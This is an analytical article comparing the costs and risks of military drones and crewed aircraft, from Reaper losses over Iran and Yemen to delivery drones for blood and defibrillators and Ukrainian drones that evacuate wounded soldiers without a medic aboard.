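The best official study, the Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), uses roughly this method. The office, which estimates costs for Congress, compared the Air Force's RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance drone, with the Navy's P-8. *A Note on Estimating the Relative Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Keating, Kerman and Arthur, 2022) sets out the reasoning for economists, arguing that ordinary hourly costs understate the cost of drones, which have shorter lives and crash more often.

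Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021) reproduces the main figures.

| | RQ-4 drone | P-8 crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring cost per flying hour | $18,700 | $29,900 |
| Purchase price per aircraft | $239 million | $307 million |
| Flying hours per aircraft per year | 945 | 589 (projected) |
| Aircraft destroyed per million flying hours | 23 | 0 |
| Life-cycle cost per flying hour | $35,200 | $42,300 |

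The RQ-4 drone's recurring costs per flight hour are 38% lower than the P-8's. Including the purchase price narrows the gap to 17%, even though the drone is also cheaper to buy, because its price is spread over fewer hours. Subtracting recurring costs from the totals in the table leaves a purchase price of $16,500 per hour for the RQ-4 and $12,400 for the P-8, so the analysts must have expected about 14,500 hours from each drone and nearly 25,000 from each P-8. At 23 losses per million hours, a drone would have a more than one in four chance of being destroyed before reaching 14,500 hours.

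The Global Hawk still costs about $7,100 an hour less than the P-8. But that figure is based on a projection that the P-8 would fly 589 hours a year, and the real fleet had been flying more than that, which would narrow the gap. The P-8 was also young, and aircraft get more expensive to maintain as they age, which would widen the gap again. The two aircraft do different work, since a P-8 hunts submarines and can carry much more equipment than a Global Hawk.

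The losses in the study come from 25 years when few enemies could reach a Global Hawk. No newer official comparison seems to have replaced the study. Its 17% figure is still the best available estimate for surveillance in fairly safe airspace, but the airspace over Yemen and Iran has been much less safe.

### When the drones get shot down

The Houthis shot down seven Reapers in the spring of 2025 alone, according to Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet*. In October, the Congressional Research Service listed 45 Reapers lost in the Iran war, a figure that is already out of date. Truthout's *Iran Has Shot Down Over $1 Billion Worth of US Drones* relays a New York Times count of 51 Reapers and 18 Gray Eagles, a related Army drone, lost by early December. Eight drones were lost in November, supposedly a quiet month. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell,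 told the Times that most of its information was inaccurate.

Besides the Reapers lost to Iran's air defences, some crashed after their operators lost contact with them, an official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Nobody has published how many crashed this way. Crewed aircraft mostly avoid this type of accident, and it should be counted in the drone's chance of loss.

Estimates of what a Reaper costs vary widely. Air Force accident reports have valued them at $13 million to $26 million, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, confirmed a figure of about $16 million to Task & Purpose. But the Air Force told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a Reaper can cost $30 million to $50 million depending on its sensors and weapons, and Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, who runs the service's modernisation, gave senators the same upper figure in May, Breaking Defense reported. At $16 million to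 $50 million each, the 51 Reapers were worth about $800 million to $2.5 billion. In September the Congressional Budget Office put all American equipment losses in the war up to 1 August at $1.9 billion to $3.3 billion, depending on what the Pentagon replaces, according to the Congressional Research Service.

How much the losses add to the cost of a flying hour depends on how many hours the Reapers flew, which the Pentagon has not published. If 20 were in the air around the clock from the start of the war to mid-August, when officials put losses at 45, they flew about 80,000 hours, and one was lost roughly every 1,800 hours. This probably overestimates the hours, since fighting slowed after the April ceasefire. At $30 million each, the losses cost about $17,000 per flying hour, which is more than the Air Force's hourly rate for an F-16 and about twenty times the official Reaper rate of $830.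 With 40 Reapers in the air, the figure would halve but still be about ten times the official rate.

Crewed aircraft have a loss charge too. Enemy fire brought down two in the war's first 13,000 missions. Even at a deliberately high $100 million per aircraft, that comes to about $15,000 per mission, or a few thousand dollars an hour. But this comparison favours crewed jets, because they do not usually circle slowly over air defences for a day at a time. A fighter sent to do the Reaper's job would be much more likely to be shot down than on an average mission.

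Crewed flying also carries the cost of rescuing downed crews, which the formula leaves out. President Trump told reporters that the rescue of the F-15E's crew in April involved 68 fighters, 48 tankers, 13 rescue aircraft and four bombers. At the hourly rates for an F-16, a KC-135, an HH-60W and a B-52, a force of that size costs about $2.5 million an hour when every aircraft is in the air. The aircraft left behind cost far more. The two MC-130J transports alone were worth over $100 million each, together as much as six or seven Reapers. Spread over the 13,000 missions, the two transports add about $15,000 to each, which doubles the loss charge. Cantwell, the retired general, told Task & Purpose that he would much rather lose "robot planes" than launch a hundred aircraft to save one pilot.

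The Air Force's chief of staff, Ken Wilsbach, takes a similar view. He said that no other aircraft came close to the Reaper's number of strikes on Iran, and that it made them without risking crews, according to The EurAsian Times (2026). His argument is about value for money, and it could be right even if a Reaper hour cost as much as an F-16 hour. Testing it would require calculating the cost per target hit from strike and flight records that the Air Force has not released.

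A replacement price is useful only if a replacement can be bought. The Air Force ended fiscal 2025 with 182 Reapers and had about 135 by May 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper*. (Published counts of the pre-war fleet differ, and some are much higher.) The service had earlier set its minimum at 189, according to Defence Industry Europe (2026), so it was slightly short before the war with Iran began and 54 short afterwards. General Atomics has closed the production line for this model. In June the Air Force was planning to buy whatever unused Reapers the company still had, according to TWZ's *USAF Scrambling To Buy What Few MQ-9 Reapers It Can Find* (2026). By mid-August about a quarter of the fleet had been lost in the war, according to ynet Global's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026). Losing a Reaper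 now also means losing surveillance somewhere else in the world, which the replacement price does not include.

The Air Force has concluded that it needs a cheaper drone than the Reaper. "We are going through them at a rate that is concerning to us", Niemi said in September (Military Times, 2026). The service wants successors that cost $10 million each, according to Trevithick (2026) in *USAF Wants MQ-9 Reaper Successor At A Fraction Of The Cost*. It had planned to have 20 ready by fiscal 2031 and may bring that forward by about two years. At the loss rate guessed above, losses of a $10 million drone would cost about $5,600 per flying hour instead of $17,000.

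A price of $10 million may not be realistic. Niemi admitted that repeating the Reaper's approach would produce an aircraft that costs about as much, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Since sensors account for much of a Reaper's price, a successor at a third of the cost will probably have less capable sensors, carry less, or both.

Uncrewed fighters cost more than people tend to assume. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said he wanted the first ones, meant to fly alongside crewed jets, to cost a quarter to a third as much as an F-35. That meant roughly $20 million to $30 million each, or about the price of a Reaper. An air force could lose three or four of them for the price of one F-35 without losing a pilot, but losing a dozen would still cost roughly $240 million to $360 million.

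### A worked rescue

The same formula gives a more striking result for rescue, because the drones are much smaller. StarGate, a Ukrainian drone that carries one wounded soldier, costs about €45,000, can lift 150 kilograms and has a range of 30 kilometres, according to Euronews' *Ukraine bets on flying evacuation drones to get wounded soldiers out* (2026). If the enemy or an accident destroys one on every sixth flight, the loss charge is €45,000 ÷ 6, or €7,500 per flight.

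If a crewed helicopter worth $20 million has a 5% chance of being lost on the same mission, its loss charge is $1 million. The $20 million is a round figure for a new Black Hawk, whose price varies with its equipment. The 5% is the hypothetical rate for strong air defences from the previous section, which also gives real rates for comparison. The flying cost assumes two hours in a UH-60M.

| Aircraft and conditions | Chance of loss per mission | Loss charge | Flying cost | Total |
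|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk, US Army accident rate, 2019–23 | 0.0017% | $340 | $8,700 | $9,000 |
| Black Hawk, Iraq and Afghanistan, all losses | 0.015% | $3,000 | $8,700 | $11,700 |
| Black Hawk, hypothetical | 1% | $200,000 | $8,700 | $209,000 |
| Black Hawk, hypothetical | 5% | $1,000,000 | $8,700 | $1,009,000 |
| StarGate, hypothetical | 17% | €7,500 | Unpublished, probably small | At least €7,500 |

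The drone is more than a hundred times cheaper in the bottom two rows, but in the top two the difference nearly disappears and can reverse. If one StarGate in six fails to complete its flight, five patients arrive for every €45,000 drone lost, which is €9,000 per patient. A helicopter that picked up two patients per mission, the average in Vietnam, would have cost about $5,900 per patient at the loss rates of Iraq and Afghanistan. It would also have taken them to a hospital, while a drone with a range of 30 kilometres may only get them to another vehicle.

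Losses add less to the cost of a drone mission than to the cost of a helicopter mission only if the helicopter would go down more than about once in 2,700 missions. Helicopters in Iraq and Afghanistan went down at less than half that rate. The cost comparison ignores the exchange rate, which makes little difference here.

Removing the crew from a Black Hawk changes these figures very little. The aircraft still costs about $20 million, plus the autonomy kit, so at a 5% loss rate it still loses $1 million per mission on average. Removing the crew keeps them out of danger, but nearly all the savings in the StarGate example come from using a small, cheap aircraft. Such an aircraft is possible only without a crew, because a €45,000 helicopter could not carry two pilots, a crew chief, a medic and a patient.

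Handford, Reeves and Parker of the British Army argue in *Prospective use of unmanned aerial vehicles for military medical evacuation* that unmanned aircraft have "a clear cost benefit" over crewed ones, but they give no figures of their own. Their claim looks right for small drones in dangerous airspace and unproven for large pilotless helicopters.

The sum also leaves out the team needed to launch the drone, charge its batteries and plan its route, and perhaps other drones to watch the route. It doesn't count the flights that will turn back because of weather or jamming, which use up time and equipment without rescuing anyone. Nor does it include the training and special gear that soldiers at the pick-up point may need to load the patient.

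The biggest omission is the value of the lives lost. The US Department of Transportation values a life at roughly $13 million when it weighs the cost of safety measures. If a helicopter with four crew is lost on 5% of missions, and half of those aboard die each time, one crew member dies every ten missions on average. That adds $1.3 million per mission, more than the charge for the helicopter itself. The same method must also count the patient in the drone. If half of the losses happened on the way back, one patient in twelve would go down with the aircraft. Even if half of those patients survived, the deaths would add about $540,000 per flight, far more than the €7,500. Patients in the helicopter also run a risk, though a smaller one in this example, and they have a medic with them, whose care this calculation leaves out.

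The drone's low price is little reason to choose it when a helicopter would come, but it matters a great deal when none would, because the alternative is then to leave the soldier where he is or send several others to carry him out.

### Blood and defibrillators

Delivery is a simpler case, because a drone that brings blood or a defibrillator replaces a driver or a courier and doesn't take a clinician away from a patient. If it crashes, only the drone and its cargo are lost. Gharst and Tulio (2026), writing for the US Army War College, name expendability as an advantage of medical drones in general, but the word only really fits delivery flights.

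The best evidence comes from Rwanda, where the company Zipline has flown blood to rural hospitals since 2016. In a 2022 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues examined 12,733 orders delivered between March 2017 and the end of 2019, of which 43% were emergencies. The average delivery took about 50 minutes, which was 79 minutes less than the estimated driving time and 98 minutes less than recorded road deliveries. The time saved ranged from three minutes to three and a half hours, depending on distance and road conditions.

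Blood waste also fell after the drones arrived, with about seven fewer units expiring at hospitals each month, a drop of 67% after a year. Blood keeps for only a few weeks, and a hospital that can get more within the hour does not have to stockpile rare types. This saving appears in the blood bank's budget, so the cost per flight hour does not include it. The researchers compared hospitals before and after the change without randomising them, so other improvements could have contributed. They also did not measure whether more patients survived or what the service cost per delivery.

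The cost of delivering defibrillators by drone comes mainly from keeping the drones on standby and depends very little on the hours flown. Rescuers have only a few minutes to respond to a cardiac arrest, so a network has to keep drones ready all over a region, and most of them will go unused on most days. Suppose a drone station costs $50,000 a year. If it answers ten cardiac arrests a year, each flight costs $5,000, and if it answers one, that flight costs $50,000.

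Studies that model networks of defibrillator drones, including in North Carolina and Germany, have generally found them good value by the usual standards of health spending. But their results depend on someone at the scene fetching the device and using it. In Sweden, Sofia Schierbeck and colleagues tested this in real emergencies and reported the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023. Drones delivered defibrillators to 55 suspected cardiac arrests and arrived before the ambulance in 37 of them, typically by a little over three minutes. Eighteen of those 37 were real cardiac arrests, and bystanders attached the device in only six. Two patients received a shock, and one of them survived. One survivor from 55 deliveries may still justify the expense, since the value placed on saving a life would cover many drones, but it's far too few to calculate a reliable cost per life.

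There is less evidence from military use. *Army medics were moving blood to the frontlines with drones* (Task & Purpose, 2025) describes a trial by the US Army's 173rd Airborne Brigade at an exercise in Lithuania in May 2025. A drone moved blood three to four kilometres in four minutes, a trip that could take five soldiers in a field ambulance 20 to 30 minutes. Cyril Clayton, a senior medic in the brigade, estimated that using the drone cut the number of people at risk "from probably five to two". Each load was about 18 units, enough for roughly five casualties.

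The brigade made two flights of that length and three shorter rehearsals, none of them under fire. The operators also needed a tent, a generator to charge the batteries and a viewing station, and the estimate of two people may not include everyone who looked after this equipment.

Range is the other difficulty. Clayton expected distances of 20 to 30 kilometres in a real war, which would take 20 to 40 minutes each way at the speed of the Lithuanian flights, about 45 to 60 kilometres an hour. The teams weren't confident of flying for more than 30 minutes on a battery, and they kept the drones within five kilometres to stay in contact. A drone for the longer trip would cost more because it would need a better battery and either a longer-range link or enough autonomy to fly without one. It would probably still be cheaper than an ambulance with five soldiers in it, but the exercise did not test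 that.

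## Evacuating the wounded with no medic on board

The small drones that have evacuated wounded people so far carry the patient alone, with nobody on board to clear his airway or tighten a tourniquet. Until autumn 2026, this kind of evacuation was mostly limited to planning and tests with dummies. Then Ukrainian units began publishing videos of real flights.

### The Ukrainian flights

On 19 October 2026 the Ukrainian military and the manufacturer Gurzuf Defense announced that a drone had lifted a badly wounded infantryman out of a front-line position, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian forces evacuate injured soldier from front-line position by drone*. The drone was a six-rotor Heavy Shot Ayudag-6, which usually carries ammunition and supplies. The mission covered 62 kilometres in just under 75 minutes. The soldier had spent nearly 500 days at the position, apparently most of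 them unhurt.

A week later an assault regiment, CODE 9.2, reported two rescues with StarGate, the drone from the previous section's cost comparison. Its manufacturer, SkyFall, designed it for this job, with six rotors, a closed capsule around a stretcher and a top speed of 105 kilometres an hour. SkyFall soon told Interfax-Ukraine about a third rescue, and by mid-November it had announced a sixth. The latest count is seven, from *Los nuevos drones aéreos ucranianos ya evacuan a militares heridos* (2026), a report of 21 November by the Spanish news agency EFE, published in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. With the Ayudag-6 passenger, that makes eight men.

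All eight cases are successes, reported by the units that flew the missions and the companies that make the drones. The flights almost certainly happened, since reporters from three news agencies have interviewed StarGate passengers in hospital, though the accounts disagree about which of the first two men flew first. No full list of attempts is available. No report of a drone lost with a casualty aboard had surfaced by early December, but a regiment trying to persuade frightened soldiers to board a capsule has little reason to publicise such a loss.

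The Ayudag-6 flight may not have been the first drone evacuation of a wounded soldier. According to Business Insider, *The Economist* reported in 2023 that Ukraine was already moving wounded soldiers on cargo drones that could lift 180 kilograms. Business Insider added that the number of flights and their locations were unclear. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine Makes Battlefield History With World's First Drone Airlift of Wounded Soldier* (2026) notes that the defence publication Janes calls the October rescue the first *documented* case, which is safer wording than "world first".

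### From the call to the handover

So far, these rescues have begun after ordinary methods failed. Konstiantyn, the 49-year-old Ayudag-6 passenger, was alone at an observation post near Kupiansk after Russian strikes killed his comrade and wounded him in both legs. Several attempts to fetch him failed, at least one with a ground robot, according to the hospital's account in Censor.NET's *Defence Forces carried out world’s first aerial evacuation from front line*. Artem Litvin, one of the first StarGate passengers, lost a foot in an explosion. Four ground robots set out for him, and none got halfway. A party of soldiers walked for days and got no closer than 11 kilometres.

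Somebody then has to keep the casualty alive until the aircraft is ready. Konstiantyn's company dropped him food, water, antibiotics, painkillers and antiseptic by drone. Litvin had put two tourniquets on himself and tried to help his comrade Siava, who was more badly wounded and died after 48 hours. Litvin then lived on drone deliveries for another eight days. StarGate's third passenger, 54-year-old Andriy, flew out 57 days after a landmine wounded him.

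Everyone who has flown had already survived a wait of days or weeks, except possibly the later passengers, about whom less is public. Siava, who needed a surgeon within hours, is not among the successes because no drone came in time. The flights therefore provide a lot of evidence about moving people with mangled limbs, but very little about moving people who are bleeding internally.

Preparation takes much longer than flying. The Ayudag-6 mission took seven days to prepare, according to CBS News' *Ukraine's military evacuates wounded soldier with aerial drone in apparent world-first* (2026). New Atlas' *Ukrainian hexacopter drone executes world-first aerial medevac* reported that engineers added a satellite link, a winch, a harness and a thermal camera, and altered the airframe to reduce the patient's swinging. CODE 9.2 also needed a week to prepare its first StarGate flight. It has since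 cut that to about 12 hours, EFE reported.

Other troops then have to open a route. For the Ayudag-6, they flew decoy drones, watched the airspace and protected the flight against jamming. A ground robot in the same operation was destroyed on the way. For StarGate, several units provided covering fire and heavy Vampire bomber drones attacked Russian positions, according to the regiment's account in *CODE 9.2 carried out two aerial evacuations of wounded soldiers from battlefield*. Flying without a crew put no aircrew at risk, but the Ayudag-6 mission involved three brigades, and some of their soldiers were within reach of Russian drones.

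The crew can call the mission off at this stage. StarGate's pilot, call sign KVN, suspended one flight before take-off because Russian attack drones had appeared, and a second attempt also ended early, according to The Straits Times' *In the ‘kill zone’, Ukraine bets on flying evacuation drones*. The casualty, Yevgen, flew on the third try. The two earlier attempts are the clearest failures in the public record, and neither caused harm.

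Loading probably excludes more of the wounded than any other step. Konstiantyn received a harness on one flight, and a drone with a winch came on the next. His comrades had sent him an instruction video the day before, and they talked him through clipping himself on. The operators used a camera on the drone to check that he was secure, according to *Ucraina a evacuat un soldat rănit cu drona*. StarGate lands instead of hovering, which is easier for the patient, but the landing site can be hazardous. Yevgen's was a field of tall grass full of the fibre-optic cable that some attack drones trail behind them, and the soldiers feared the aircraft would snag, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine’s military debuts aerial rescue drones hoping to cut evacuation times*. Litvin crawled to the drone at three in the morning, climbed in and shut the lid.

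The sixth passenger, Serhiy, could not move by himself because a drone strike had injured his arm and leg. UA.News' *The StarGate drone has evacuated a sixth wounded soldier* describes a video of a comrade dragging him across open ground to the aircraft. An unconscious soldier with nobody nearby cannot use either drone.

In the air, the main dangers are attack drones, gunfire from either side, weather, mechanical failure and jamming. A person flies StarGate with a joystick from up to 30 kilometres away, and its software takes over when the link is cut. When StarGate carried Yevgen, at a height of about 100 metres, Russian jammers cut KVN's link partway. The drone hovered for a few seconds before the software took control until the link came back. While the link was down, nobody could have changed the destination or aborted the flight, so people were briefly out of the loop. On another flight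 the enemy blocked satellite navigation, and the drone found its way without it.

The Ayudag-6 had less spare range and carrying capacity. Published figures for its payload run from 70 to 130 kilograms, and the Kyiv Independent put its range at up to 25 kilometres. If the 62 kilometres covered the trip out and back, each leg was about 31. A heavy soldier in body armour might have exceeded its payload.

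The flight ends where other soldiers can meet it, which is seldom at a hospital. Litvin's flight took about 15 minutes. He heard people shouting in Ukrainian, and they moved him to a field hospital and then to Kharkiv. Doctors needed several days to stabilise Konstiantyn, who lost both legs, and then operated on him several times.

### How much eight successes prove

Even if StarGate's seven rescues are its complete record, with no hidden failures, the aircraft could still be dangerous. A drone with a one-in-six chance of being lost on each mission, the figure in the earlier cost example, would complete seven in a row 28% of the time, because (5/6)⁷ is about 0.28. After seven missions without a loss, the usual 95% upper limit for the loss rate is about 35%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take roughly 60 missions in a row without a loss.

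Ukrainian soldiers were sceptical before the rescues began. In May, after a six-rotor prototype had lifted a man playing a casualty, Euromaidan Press asked several of them about the idea for *Wounded warriors can wait months for evacuation*. A drone specialist with the call sign Electric said that a Vampire, a comparable heavy drone, lasts about ten flights. Andrei Kushniarou, a battalion commander, thought air evacuation was fine as an extra option but too vulnerable to attack drones to become widespread. A specialist in the Azov Corps called the machine "delusional". The later rescues showed that evacuation by drone can work, but how often it will work is still unsettled.

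The alternative for most Ukrainian casualties is a ground robot. One unit lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one of them through operator error, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). That is a loss rate of about 3%, over far more missions than StarGate has flown. At 10 kilometres an hour, a ground robot takes three hours to travel 30 kilometres, while StarGate needs less than 20 minutes. But the robot can carry armour, and it won't fall from the air if something breaks. Soldier's *Robot rescue* describes a six-hour mission in which a Maul, a robot with an armoured casket for the patient, lost a wheel to a mine on the way out and took direct hits from a drone on the way back. Its passenger survived. A 400-kilogram carbon-fibre aircraft at 100 metres would probably not have survived either the mine or the drone.

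The two manufacturers disagree about when to use air rescue. Gurzuf Defense's co-founder, Pavlo Feldblium, wants it kept for casualties whom nothing else can save, the Kyiv Independent reported. SkyFall wants it to become a standard method wherever ground transport can't get through, and plans to build 1,000 StarGates a month by the end of 2026. CODE 9.2's commander also wants the flights to become routine, and in the autumn the regiment was training two crews for them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Сорвали окружение и вернули 14 сел*. A thousand drones a month would be far more than two crews could fly, so the shortage will soon be of trained people and spare firepower to cover them.

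### American trials

The US Army has rehearsed parts of this job but has not flown a wounded soldier this way. At the Northern Strike exercise in Michigan in August 2025, a soldier with no pilot training commanded Sikorsky's optionally piloted Black Hawk from inside the aircraft in a simulated rescue. The helicopter landed on rough ground, and troops moved the patient to a piloted Black Hawk parked tail to tail with it, according to Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025). The flight was closer to a test of whether a non-pilot can direct the helicopter than to the pilotless medical evacuation the company presents it as, since the patient was not alone and there was no enemy fire.

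In May 2026, at an exercise in Poland, the 2nd Cavalry Regiment strapped a test dummy under a Flowcopter FC-100, an oversized quadcopter. Task & Purpose (2026) reported that the aircraft burns fuel instead of using batteries and can carry 150 kilograms for more than five hours. On paper, that endurance would solve the range problem that limits StarGate. The same article quotes Air Force doctors who wrote in *Military Medicine* in 2025 that early exercises "have shown promise" but that payload, the lack of medical staff on board and the absence of suitable triage rules were still obstacles. Testing with a dummy helps to show whether the straps hold, but not what happens when a patient chokes, bleeds or gets cold in flight.

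### What a patient alone cannot get

A NATO research group spent three years studying which casualties could safely fly alone and published *Safe Ride Standards for Casualty Evacuation Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* in 2012. The group found such flights ethically, legally, clinically and operationally acceptable as long as they did not increase the risk to the casualty. In practice, the patient's bleeding should be under control, he should be breathing without help and firmly restrained, and the flight should be less dangerous for him than staying where he is.

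The last condition matters most. A drone flight with a one in ten chance of death easily meets it if nobody else is coming, but not if an ambulance will arrive in half an hour. *Developing TCCC Guidelines for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Casualty Evacuation* (Parker, 2020) considers the question for the American military's standard guidelines on battlefield first aid. Its example is a soldier with an injured arm or leg at a forward base, with no clear plan for evacuation, when a cargo drone happens to be flying back empty.

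The first two conditions rule out many of the most severely injured. An unconscious man on his back can choke on blood, vomit or his own tongue, and his brain starts to suffer lasting damage after about five minutes without oxygen. A medic can roll him, clear his mouth and hold his jaw forward in seconds, but someone has to be there to do it. Kushniarou raised this danger with ground robots, in which the wounded often have to lie on their backs in a metal box. Even StarGate's short 15-minute flight is long enough for a blocked airway to cause lasting brain damage.

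A chest wound can kill more gradually. Air leaks from the damaged lung into the chest and cannot get out, so the pressure rises until it collapses the lung and squeezes the veins that return blood to the heart. Medics call this a tension pneumothorax and relieve it by pushing a needle through the chest wall. They may have to repeat this, because the needle can kink or clot. A medic who treats the patient before loading can't be sure the treatment will last the journey.

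Trapped air expands with altitude, but the effect is small at drone heights. Air pressure at 100 metres is about 1% lower than at sea level, so the trapped air expands by about 1%. At 3,000 metres, where a large pilotless helicopter on a long route might cross mountains, it would expand by nearly 45%, which could matter a great deal.

Someone has to watch a drip, because the line can come loose or run dry. Too much fluid is also harmful, since it raises blood pressure enough to disturb new clots and dilutes the substances that form them. So the medic either gives blood before the flight or accepts that the patient will get none until landing.

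Cold makes bleeding worse because blood clots poorly when the body is much colder than normal, and people who have lost a lot of blood produce less heat. StarGate's capsule keeps the wind off, but the Ayudag-6 carried its passenger in an open harness at an average of about 50 kilometres an hour. On a 5°C night, wind at that speed chills bare skin about as fast as calm air just below freezing. He could have worn a blanket or a thermal bag, but nobody could have fixed it if it had come loose.

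The time limit on tourniquets is a reason to fly a patient out without a medic rather than wait. A tourniquet stops bleeding from a limb but also cuts off blood to everything below it. Muscle damage begins after about two hours, and after six a surgeon will often have to amputate. A patient who is stable under the NATO criteria may therefore still be losing a leg while he waits, and an estimate of deaths alone would not include this.

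The NATO group also found that nobody knew how much vibration an injured person can safely take. The usual international standard for whole-body vibration covers people in normal health, but shaking that only annoys a healthy passenger might shift a broken bone or disturb a clot. Army researchers later put sensors in a DP-14, a two-rotor drone, to measure the shock, vibration, noise and temperature a patient would experience, according to AirMed&Rescue. They apparently have not published the results. Litvin found StarGate much more comfortable than a ground robot, where he said you feel every bump. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the ride would be safe for someone with a clot.

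### Time against care

Two studies from Afghanistan show why it is hard to choose between a fast flight and an attended one. One found large benefits from speed and the other from better care on board.

In 2009 Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, ordered that helicopters bring critically injured troops to treatment within an hour. Russ Kotwal and colleagues examined the effect in *JAMA Surgery* in 2016, using records of 21,089 American casualties from 2001 to 2014. The share of casualties who died fell from 13.7% before the order to 7.6% after it. Among the 4,542 casualties with detailed records, the median transport time fell from 90 minutes to 43. The researchers estimated that the change had saved 359 lives.

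The study compares two periods, so anything else that improved between them could account for part of the gain. The military moved surgical teams and helicopters closer to the fighting, and some helicopters began to carry blood. Most of the improvement came before patients reached a hospital, when speed and care on the way both matter. Among the critically injured, after adjustment, 25.7% of those who travelled within an hour died before reaching a hospital, compared with 30.2% of those who took longer. That difference is much smaller than the one in the headline figures. The gap was far wider between those who received a blood transfusion (6.8%) and those who did not (51%), but this comparison is badly skewed because a soldier has to live long enough to get the blood.

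Robert Mabry and colleagues compared medical helicopter crews in a 2012 paper in the *Journal of Trauma and Acute Care Surgery*. The standard Army medical helicopter then carried one medic with basic emergency training. One National Guard unit flew with paramedics trained in critical care, many of whom did the same job at home. Among 671 severely injured patients, 8% of those carried by the Guard unit died within 48 hours, compared with 15% of those carried by standard crews. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the risk of death within 48 hours was about two-thirds lower with the Guard unit.

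The study did not assign patients at random, and the units served at different times. The Guard unit also brought the rest of its civilian system, including closer supervision by doctors, so the paramedics may not account for all of the difference in survival. If better training saves that many lives on a short flight, flying patients with no medic on board would probably lead to more deaths, but the study can't be used to estimate how many because every patient in it had a medic.

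A 2017 *JAMA* study by Stacy Shackelford and colleagues helps to separate the two effects. It covered 502 severely wounded Americans. Of the 55 who received blood before reaching a hospital, three died within a day, compared with 85 of the other 447. The benefit appeared only when the transfusion began within about 15 minutes of the helicopter's arrival. A patient who is losing blood therefore needs both blood and a surgeon quickly, and on a drone with no medic he gets neither until it lands.

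Drones can also bring care to the patient. When Russian fire stopped medics of the Azov Brigade from evacuating a man with a neck wound, they had a drone drop two units of red cells and some plasma and gave him the transfusion in a trench, according to Euromaidan Press' *Innovation under fire* (2025). He was later driven out under repeated attack and survived. This worked because medics were already with him, whereas Litvin had nobody who could have given him blood.

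NATO's guidance on forward air evacuation, *AAMedP-1.5*, assumes that patients are often untreated or barely stable when loaded, and it calls for trained carers in flight whenever possible. The words "whenever possible" leave open whether to fly a patient when no carer can come.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. If a casualty waits for a medic, his chance of dying is

*1 − (1 − hourly risk while waiting)^hours × (1 − risk on the attended trip)*

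If he flies alone at once, it is

*1 − (1 − chance the drone is lost on the way back) × (1 − chance he dies for want of a medic)*

This example assumes that the medic is six hours away and the attended trip has a 2% risk. A Vampire's lifespan of ten flights implies a loss rate of about 10% per round trip, and the patient is aboard for half the trip, so the example uses 5% for the drone. The medical risks below are guesses to show the pattern, because nobody has measured them.

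| Casualty | Risk per hour of waiting | Risk of dying in flight for want of a medic | Dies if he waits six hours | Dies if he flies alone now | Flying is safer if the medic is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a foot; tourniquet holding, awake | 1% | 1% | 8% | 6% | 4 hours away |
| Bleeding inside the abdomen | 15% | 5% | 63% | 10% | 30 minutes away |
| Unconscious; a comrade is holding his airway open | 3% | 30% | 18% | 34% | 13 hours away |

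The man with internal bleeding gains most from flying, although he fails the NATO condition about controlled bleeding, because he needs a surgeon and a medic without blood can do little for him. The unconscious man should wait unless the delay is very long, because the comrade beside him is keeping him alive. The result is close for the man who lost a foot. He would do slightly better to wait if the drone's chance of being lost on the way back rose from 5% to 7%, and seven successful missions are too few to distinguish between those rates.

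The table also assumes that the drone is ready to leave immediately, but CODE 9.2 needs about 12 hours to organise a flight. A man with a 15% chance of dying each hour has only a 14% chance of surviving that long. The man who lost a foot would probably still be alive, but he should take the drone only if the medic were more than about 16 hours away. That is often the case in Ukraine, where some of the wounded wait for weeks or months, but it would almost never happen in a war with working helicopter ambulances. Shortening the preparation from 12 hours to one would help the most severely wounded more than making the drone faster.

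### The US Army Medical Department's objection

The US Army's medical branch opposed evacuating casualties by air without an attendant long before it was possible. Its training centre issued memoranda in 2006, 2009 and 2013 that called unattended robotic casualty evacuation "unacceptable", according to *Left Behind* (Scharre, 2014). The 2013 memorandum allowed an unmanned vehicle to drag a casualty a short distance out of the line of fire, which the Army calls casualty extraction, but not to carry him any further without a human attendant.

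The department had two reasons. It wanted unmanned aircraft to meet safety requirements at least as strict as those for piloted ones. It also held that medical ethics and international conventions set a standard of care during the journey, and that "medical personnel must accompany patients" to meet it.

Scharre accepted both concerns but rejected the blanket ban. He wanted the Army to judge each unmanned vehicle separately, because some would be unsafe for patients and others might not be. He argued that a dedicated medical aircraft (MEDEVAC) should keep its medic until a machine can provide equal care. CASEVAC is for occasions when no such aircraft is available, and an unattended flight may then be the only way to reach a surgeon. He wanted the commander on the ground to weigh the loss of care against the speed, and he proposed that the Army pay for any changes cargo drones would need to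 carry people safely.

The department compared the flight with a helicopter ambulance, and by that standard it fails, while Scharre, like the NATO group before him, compared it with leaving the casualty behind. The Army's rules for ordinary CASEVAC tend to support his comparison, since they already allow a commander to put a casualty in a truck without treatment when leaving him is riskier. There seems little reason in principle to treat a drone differently, although a truck has a driver who can stop if the patient starts to choke.

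The department's position looks stronger when one considers how commanders would use medical drones. Because a drone is easier to send than a helicopter with four people in it, a busy commander may send one even when a medic could have come within the hour. The Afghan studies suggest that some patients would die as a result. Scharre's rule forbids sending a drone in that case, but it depends on a commander making a medical judgement in a hurry. SkyFall wants to make unattended flights standard, which will test how well commanders follow such a rule.

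The Ukrainian flights have shown that Scharre was right on the narrower question. No medic was on the way to Konstiantyn, and leaving him at his post would have been worse than flying him out. The flights don't show that flying without a medic is good enough for a patient who has a better option.

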